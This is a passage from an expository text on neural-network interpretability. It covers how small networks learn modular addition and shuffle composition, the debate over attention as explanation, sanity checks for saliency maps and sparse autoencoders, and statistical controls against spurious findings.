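| Remove those ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove every wave from the scores except those of the five circles | 70% lower |

Keeping only the parts described as essential slightly improved the network's performance, while removing them made it worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores also raised the loss significantly.

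The account also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tested the network from earlier stages of training, first with only the five circles and then, on the training pairs, without them. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network made no use of the circles. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than memorising did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.

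*Progress measures* of this kind are some of the best evidence that the account captured something real, because someone watching only the test results would have seen no progress for 8,000 rounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. However, Nanda and colleagues had to work out the network's final algorithm before they knew what to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

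### Averaging positions instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found an algorithm that seemed different. They called the method of adding angles the Clock. It requires multiplying coordinates, and they thought attention layers made this possible. When they fixed the attention so that both inputs always contributed equally, the network still learned to add, but by a method they called the Pizza.

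The Pizza averages the positions of the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 7 and 8 is the point (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their average is at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs whose answer is 3 have averages on the line through these two points, which passes through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the average is closest to, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

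With a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$

Here $w$ is the angle per step, or 30° on the clock. The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the average from the centre. For 7 and 8 it is 0.97, so it makes little difference. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The factor is then zero, and every answer gets the same score. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although their sum is 10 and the sum of 1 and 7 is 8.

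With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. Using several circles reduces the problem, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 33% of pairs right. With three circles, it got 91% right, while the Clock network got every pair right.

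They used two measurements to tell the methods apart:

- **Dependence on distance.** In the Pizza, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues calculated how much this score still varied among pairs the same distance apart, compared with how much it varied overall. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.
- **Symmetry.** The Pizza adds the two positions together, so a small shift in either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of shifting one input depends on where the other is. On a scale where 100% means that the effects always point in the same direction, the Pizza network scored 99% and the Clock network 33%.

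As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased how much the network could use attention, the trained networks went fairly abruptly from resembling Pizzas to resembling Clocks. Wider networks needed more attention before this happened. But by their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had arranged the numbers in circles. Others had arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work, so even on this task they had explained only a minority of their networks.

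### One algorithm or two?

Later research questioned whether networks ever learn the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that use the same circle together, instead of one at a time. The inputs to those neurons should form a ring, with one point for each answer, if the network adds angles before that layer, but fill a disc if it averages positions. The inputs filled a disc in both the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were also nearly indistinguishable in where their neurons were most active. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

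Most of Nanda and colleagues' measurements still hold. Their deletions mainly tested the end of the calculation, where the network uses the cosine and sine of the combined angle to choose an answer. Averaging positions also produces those quantities, multiplied by the extra factor. Their evidence for the earlier step, in which attention supposedly multiplies sines and cosines, was that formulas of the right kind closely fitted the activations. An account can therefore pass demanding tests of one part of a calculation and still be wrong about another.

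The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two types of network remain even though both types form a disc. Whether they amount to different algorithms depends on how much detail an algorithm should include. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, left out detail to find a description that covers every version. Their analogy is a standard method for searching a map, which stays the same however a programmer stores the list of places to visit.

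Their description starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces one remainder with several easier ones. For example, to find the remainder when 7 + 8 is divided by 12, we can divide by 3 and by 4 instead, which leaves remainders of 0 and 3. The only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 3. This doesn't work for 59 or 113, which are prime and cannot be split into smaller factors. But a wave gives similar values to certain groups of numbers, and these groups can roughly replace exact remainders. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group, and together the circles leave one number.

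McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs only a few circles for this, about the logarithm of the modulus. The number of circles in trained networks grew at that rate, whether the networks were Clocks, Pizzas or simpler ones without attention. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks also tended to favour waves that match exact remainders. These predictions held across many networks. But predicting which pairs a particular network was likely to get wrong would still require details that this description leaves out.

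### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

Additions on a clock form what mathematicians call a group, because doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single addition, and each one can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, though the order of shuffles matters, unlike the order of additions. A network can learn to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

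Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks in terms of matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can give each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They call this a representation of the group. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, so adding angles is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network scores each possible answer $c$ as

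$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for shuffle $a$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the entries on the diagonal. The sum is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

Their main network used two representations. One is +1 or −1, depending on whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is much worse than guessing.

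Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and found that networks always used representations, but identical networks that started from different random weights could use different ones. Studying one network therefore didn't tell researchers exactly which representations they would find in another. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a 2026 paper, gives mathematical grounds for expecting representations to appear. But according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out which ones a network uses only after training it.

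Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and concluded instead that most neurons track where particular cards go. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the card that starts in fifth place ends up in first. The first shuffle moves this card to some place, and the second brings the card from some place to the front, so the fifth card reaches the front only if those two places are the same. The network assigns the five places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the neuron subtracts one value from the other, so the result is zero only if the places match.

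Neurons replace negative numbers with zero, so one neuron outputs zero both for a match and for a negative result. A second neuron subtracts in the opposite order, and the two outputs are both zero only for a match. There are 25 combinations of starting and final places, and knowing which of them match is enough to identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that share one such match form a coset, which gives this account its name.

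Both teams had tested their explanations by intervening on the network, and each team's results seemed to support its own explanation. Stander and colleagues said that comparing the two interpretations took extensive effort. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even when the task is this simple and mathematicians understand it completely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were partly right. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the neurons used those particular values, when many others would also give zero for a match. Wu and colleagues noticed that the 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, just as a shuffle moves five cards. The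 neurons compare these points in pairs, and there are 25 possible pairs. This explains why each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and why its values depend on where a card goes, as Stander and colleagues observed.

It also explained why networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The less common set needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

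### Proofs as a test of understanding

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy. Without understanding the shuffling network, anyone can prove its accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs, or prove instantly that it is at least 0%. Proving a high accuracy with much less work than checking every pair requires some knowledge of how the network operates.

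For example, if the network for the 12-hour clock really adds angles, its scores depend only on $a + b - c$, so the right answer wins by the same margin for all 144 pairs. Testing one pair is then enough. Someone who didn't know this would have to test them all.

No trained network matches its explanation perfectly, so the proof has to allow for the difference. A program first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer is ahead of its closest rival. It then calculates the largest effect that the differences between the ideal and real networks could have on this lead. The real network must get a pair right if

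$\text{lead in the ideal network} > \text{largest possible effect of the differences}.$

The share of pairs that meet this condition is the guaranteed accuracy. The program does not assume the explanation is true. If the explanation is false, the ideal network will differ from the real one and the guarantee will drop. If it is vague, the program will have to check so many possibilities that the proof saves little work. A short proof with a guarantee close to the true accuracy therefore requires an explanation that is both accurate and simple. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to test both at once.

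Wu and colleagues applied it to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Trying every pair of shuffles took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. A proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The representation account left the key step unexplained, and they could not get a useful guarantee from it. A proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half.

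Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as their account said. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks that matched the account, the average guarantee was 92%. All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier teams described, so without the proofs Wu and colleagues might have thought they understood every one.

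Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. Proofs have the opposite weakness, because a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation but a poor one may only mean that somebody turned the explanation into a proof badly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their coset proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

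The method treats interpretability as a property of an explanation, since a program can check the proof whether or not anyone understands it. It also doesn't rule out a rival explanation that leads to an equally short proof. This matters for McCracken and colleagues, who conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They cite Stander and colleagues' work as support, but Wu and colleagues could get no guarantee from that account. In the paper that makes the conjecture, McCracken and colleagues experimented only on clocks and left the groups between clocks and full sets of shuffles to later work.

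### From small networks to large ones

These studies show that training can produce a compact algorithm that no programmer wrote, and that people can recover much of it from the weights. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that networks trained on photographs have short descriptions. Networks trained on addition do have them, but addition already had a short description before anyone trained a network on it.

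Researchers could recognise the waves, rotations and cosets in these networks because mathematicians had studied them for generations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that in all these studies people already knew the solution, and the experiments provided evidence that the network had learned it. The paper extends the work to an infinite group, for which mathematicians also know a procedure. Nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for tasks such as writing an essay or recognising a cat.

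The small networks also had few enough inputs for researchers to try them all, and each did only one task. Language models do many tasks, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that they often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, including simple rules of thumb alongside more general methods. If Freeborn is right that networks mostly learn fragments, few will learn a single tidy algorithm. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze a one-layer network that did one kind of sum, and they expected larger models to require automated methods.

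Small unexplained differences between the ideal and real networks also weaken proofs, because they add up. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* found this when it tested the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A proof has to assume that all the differences favour the wrong answer, even if in practice they mostly cancel out. In a network with many layers, this assumption could make the guarantee worthless even if the explanation were good. The paper suggests estimating what typically happens instead, which would give up the certainty that made proofs attractive.

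Researchers have not fully explained even modular addition. A network with a single layer of neurons and no learned table of inputs uses about half as many circles as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding such a table or another layer reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why.

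## Control experiments with altered attention weights and untrained networks

Researchers have no known method to compare an explanation with when a network judges film reviews, as they do when a network does clock arithmetic. They can instead run control experiments, changing something that ought to affect the explanation or the prediction and checking whether it does.

### Altering the attention weights

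Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a negative film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". Their main type of network reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The network uses these weights to average the lists, and makes its prediction from the average:

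$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$

Here $h_t$ is the list for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A result near 0 means a negative review.

Attention weights are easy to display by shading each word by its weight. In this review the network put a lot of weight on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its prediction. Many researchers had read attention weights as reasons for predictions, including one of the two who wrote *Attention is not Explanation*. This seemed safe because the network uses the weights to calculate its prediction.

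Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention shows which words were responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared it with how much the output changes when they delete a word, and with the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against the gradient and 0.30 against deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, it scored only about 0.1 against each. The gradient and deletion usually agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention.

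Agreement was much higher, about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the more complex network mixes the words together before attention reaches them. The list of numbers for "waste" then also carries information about the rest of the review, so a high weight on that list doesn't mean the word itself mattered.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to produce different predictions. They shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights had singled out a few words. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, this search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that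 the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

For example, suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −4.6 for both "waste" and "was", because both lists contain the network's overall assessment of the review. Then their weighted average is −4.6 however the network divides its attention between them, and $\sigma(-4.6)$ is about 0.01.

The effect of attention was closer to what people expect when the network detected diabetes in hospital discharge notes. A few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

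### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures but not their experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text after training, without changing the rest of the network, so they had not shown that any network would produce those weights by itself. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, since an average film review in the data has 179 words to spread them over and only one output number has to stay the same.

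Their other objection was that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If people want only a possible explanation from it, finding an alternative doesn't make the original false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests. They first forced the network to give every word equal weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, so they dropped both, reasoning that attention can't explain much if the network works about as well without it. Next they trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from the starting point alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.

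In another test, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. It partly succeeded, but its attention differed less from the first network's than the weights Jain and Wallace had picked separately for each text. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights from several sources to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one figure (1 is best).

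| Task | Network with learned attention | Network with equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, learned attention | Simple classifier, second network's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film comments | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

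The learned attention weights guided the simple classifier well on every task. The second network's weights guided it much less well on every task except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain some real information about which words matter.

But a word can be informative about the right answer without being the reason for a particular network's prediction. A person could also mark helpful words for the simple classifier, but those marks wouldn't explain how the network works. The second network also complicates both sides' arguments. Its F1 score on film reviews was 0.905, as good as the original's, even though its attention was a poor guide, so good predictions don't require sensible-looking attention. But because it is a different network, its attention and the original's could each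 be a true account of how their own network works.

The dispute therefore depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one. For example, the late payments and the debt were both true reasons for refusing the bank's applicant. Jain and Wallace replied that if a prediction has several explanations, the model should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that earlier work which used attention to give people plausible reasons remains valid, but conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the only faithful explanation.

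Later researchers have not settled the question. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), some changed how networks learn attention to make it more faithful. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needs attention to explain a model when other measures of importance exist. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) argues for the claim in its title with experiments that measured how much attention helps people understand a model, but an explanation can be faithful without helping anyone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

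### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Suppose a bank applies an explanation method to its network before training, when the weights are still random, and the method highlights an applicant's late payments. If the method highlights them just as strongly after training, the highlight can't be evidence of what the network learned from past loans.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test methods that mark the important pixels in an image. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In a separate test they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because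 the shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show, such a network does no better than guessing on new images.

The methods differed widely:

- **The plain gradient and GradCAM** passed. GradCAM uses gradients from a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Both methods' maps changed substantially when the weights became random.
- **Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM** failed. Guided BackProp calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.
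- **Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input** gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several sets of layers had become random, but the maps no longer agreed with the originals about which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

The results were mixed because both methods multiply by the pixel values. The pixels of a black background are zero, so a digit on that background will show up in the map whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also made maps with an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a network or training data. These looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A person who judges a map by whether it picks out the bird could therefore approve a method that reveals nothing about the network.

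The random-weights test can only rule methods out. A program that coloured the pixels according to an arbitrary sum of the network's weights would pass, because new weights would give new colours. Even a failure isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. It repeated the test on images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, using networks trained to name only one of them. Guided BackProp now passed, since its maps highlighted the object the trained network had to name and looked different for a random network. When an image has only one object, a good map may be hard to tell apart from a mere outline.

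### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers who look inside language models often find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them again. It rewrites the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum of a few items from a large learned set:

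$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that stands for one feature, and $z_j$ is how active the feature is. For any one word, nearly all the $z_j$ are zero.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about the law". A model then gets passages with certain words marked and uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on those words. If its predictions are usually correct, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

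Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained-network test to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on each of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. As a further control, they ran the trained models on noise, replacing each word's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

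In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored little better than guessing. The autoencoders also reproduced the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower.

The random networks' features were simpler, though. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained networks this number rose in later layers, as expected if the network builds up more abstract ideas, but features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. "The word 'span'" describes such a feature accurately and scores well, but it only identifies a word already in the text.

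Random networks may carry this kind of structure because the text already has it. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Suppose the inputs are a mixture $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are not zero. If a layer multiplies the inputs by random weights $W$, the result is

$Wx = (WD)z.$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. The noise control supports this account, because the scores collapse when it removes the link between a word and its input. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may make data look sparser than it was. They did not determine which effect matters more.

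An autoencoder that finds single-word features in a random network may therefore be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this. They conclude that a high average score can't show that training produced the features, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders did much better on a trained network than on a random one in most tests that use labelled concepts. They scored higher on the random network in one test, which checks whether changing the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied computation instead of activations by measuring how many of the features entering part of a network affect each feature leaving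 it. Each output feature depended on fewer input features in trained networks than in random ones.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 known features in small groups of a network's own activations, without an autoencoder. It found none of them in two random networks and 11 in a third. The little signal that remained came from similarities between the inputs for different words. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that features from a random network can get high scores for their descriptions. However, such features did not reappear when the autoencoder was trained again from a different random starting point, so repeating the training is a useful extra check.

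Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the reverse experiment on a trained language model with a partly random autoencoder. In some versions, they fixed the feature directions at random values or let them move only slightly from those values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
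|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the version whose directions could move, these figures are less damaging than they look, because Korznikov and colleagues let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in thousands of dimensions. But the tests still don't distinguish a decomposition the autoencoder learned freely from one that started random and could change only within limits.

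They also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. The features they found were mostly common ones. Researchers studying a real network have no list of true features to check against, so they would have known only the 71% figure.

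### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested so many points in the brain that some were bound to match by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

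*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and collaborators, compares this to explanations of random networks. As their equivalent of the salmon, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Many measurements of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Probes posed a harder problem. These are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, and one trained on the random network also did better than guessing.

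This is less mysterious than the salmon's apparent emotions. A random network still gives different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", and the probe can learn which goes with a good review. So comparing a probe with guessing doesn't show that the network worked out the sentiment. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with probes on many random copies of the network instead. If $B$ is the number of copies and $m$ is how many of them do at least as well as the trained network, then

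$p = \dfrac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$

If 7 of 100 copies match the trained network, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't rule out a random network. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none matches.

The test compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is available from the words themselves, but the probes' success there is not evidence that training added anything.

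Researchers can also randomize only one block of the network to test whether that block matters, or compare against a half-trained network to test whether a feature appeared late in training.

### Explanations as estimates

The salmon paper calls beating a random network "a low bar", as work on networks that do clock arithmetic shows. Nanda and colleagues' account of the attention step in these networks now looks wrong, but it would surely have fitted the trained network better than a random one, because a random network can't add. The control can show that training produced something, but not that researchers have described it correctly.

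Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster who estimates support for a party says which population the figure is about and how uncertain it is. A researcher explaining a network would likewise state three things: which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure mistakes. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

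$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures how far apart the answers are. A question might be "what will the output be if this activation is set to zero?" The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the smallest error.

The attention dispute fits this scheme. If the only question is what the network predicts when its attention is on a given set of words, then "waste" and "was" explain the prediction equally well. Asking what happens after "waste" is deleted from the review could distinguish between them. Asking more questions can reduce the number of explanations that fit. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed also helps, but that limit is an assumption readers need to know about.

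Asking more questions is especially useful if a network has backup routes to the same output. Removing one part of a language model may change nothing because other parts compensate, which researchers call the "hydra effect". If a network has two such routes, removing one part at a time could miss both, and removing everything outside a proposed circuit could make either one look like a complete explanation. If several explanations remain, Méloux and colleagues think researchers should report all of them, or a range, instead of picking one.

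Méloux and colleagues side with people who judge explanations by their use in predicting and controlling a model, and say there is no single correct explanation of a network. But once researchers have fixed the questions and the kinds of explanation, there is a fact about which explanation is best. Someone who agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi that every network contains one true explanation can use the same tests, because they also need evidence to identify it. Méloux and colleagues exempt studies of what people understand, as well as exploratory work, which looks for ideas to test later. They therefore treat interpretability mainly as a property of an explanation, relative to a set of questions, and leave people's understanding to other experiments.

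### Auditing the experiments

A control is useful only if researchers run it, describe it accurately and draw the right conclusion. Several groups examined this in 2026.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a paper that names the circuit for a task may assume that no other route through the network contributes. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so partly. The other two did not, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

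Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also had two people rate 30 papers, but only from the titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither rater found a section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely mention one. The raters often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

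Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of AI agents that checks a project's code as well as its text. The agents rerun the experiments, compare the results with the report and test the findings on new models or data. In a set of 30 interpretability projects, they found at least one reproducibility problem in more than 90% and at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support, in 80%. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. The agents found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers missed. When the agents could not run the code, their agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

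This doesn't mean that 90% of published findings are wrong. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and many of the failures were missing software packages or code that crashed. Each project had only one human reviewer, and all three reviewers were authors of the paper. Some problems did affect the evidence. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model, but the agents got 0.72 each time they repeated the experiment. They traced the difference to the original calculation, which had used only some of the examples.

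Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public website where researchers would post failed replications, criticisms and small follow-up results, and gradually turn them into shared guidelines. Their draft guidelines include testing a method on random networks, using randomly chosen examples instead of favourable ones, and using interventions to check correlations. They warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour.

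Their main example is two conflicting accounts of how networks combine shuffles. Both papers had passed peer review, and their accounts conflicted even though both teams had followed the guideline about interventions.

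## Counts of understandable neurons and features in large models

Explaining a language model requires choosing which units to explain it in. The network computes with neurons, and finding them requires no extra tools, but individual neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. Around 2023, many researchers turned to features that a second network learns. In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Much of the argument rests on counts of the neurons or features that people can understand.

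### Three features in two neurons

The main reason for distrusting neurons was the hypothesis of superposition, or overlapping features. Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, but needs to record three things about a text: whether it concerns law, whether it is in Korean and whether it contains a recipe. It can give each feature its own pair of activations, with the first number for neuron A and the second for neuron B:

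$\text{law} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{Korean} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{recipe} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

On a graph, these are three arrows 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron and adds the results. An English legal text produces the activations (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for law and −0.5 for each of the others. If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the readings become 1 for law and 0 for the others, which is correct.

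Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A Korean legal text produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), which give readings of 0.5 for both law and Korean instead of 1. If the text also contains a recipe, the activations are (0, 0) and the network can't detect any of the three features. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts, with a greater risk of confusing them.

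A researcher who studied neuron B alone would find that Korean raises its activation and recipes lower it, for no apparent reason. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. Superposition is only one cause. If the network stored just two features, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they would not interfere with each other, but neuron A would respond equally to both. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) adds that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron by chance, even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

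### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations $x$ from a few feature directions $d_j$, calculates the strength of each feature as

$z_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$

Training adjusts $w_j$, $b_j$ and $d_j$ over millions of examples, keeping the length of each $d_j$ fixed, to make this quantity small:

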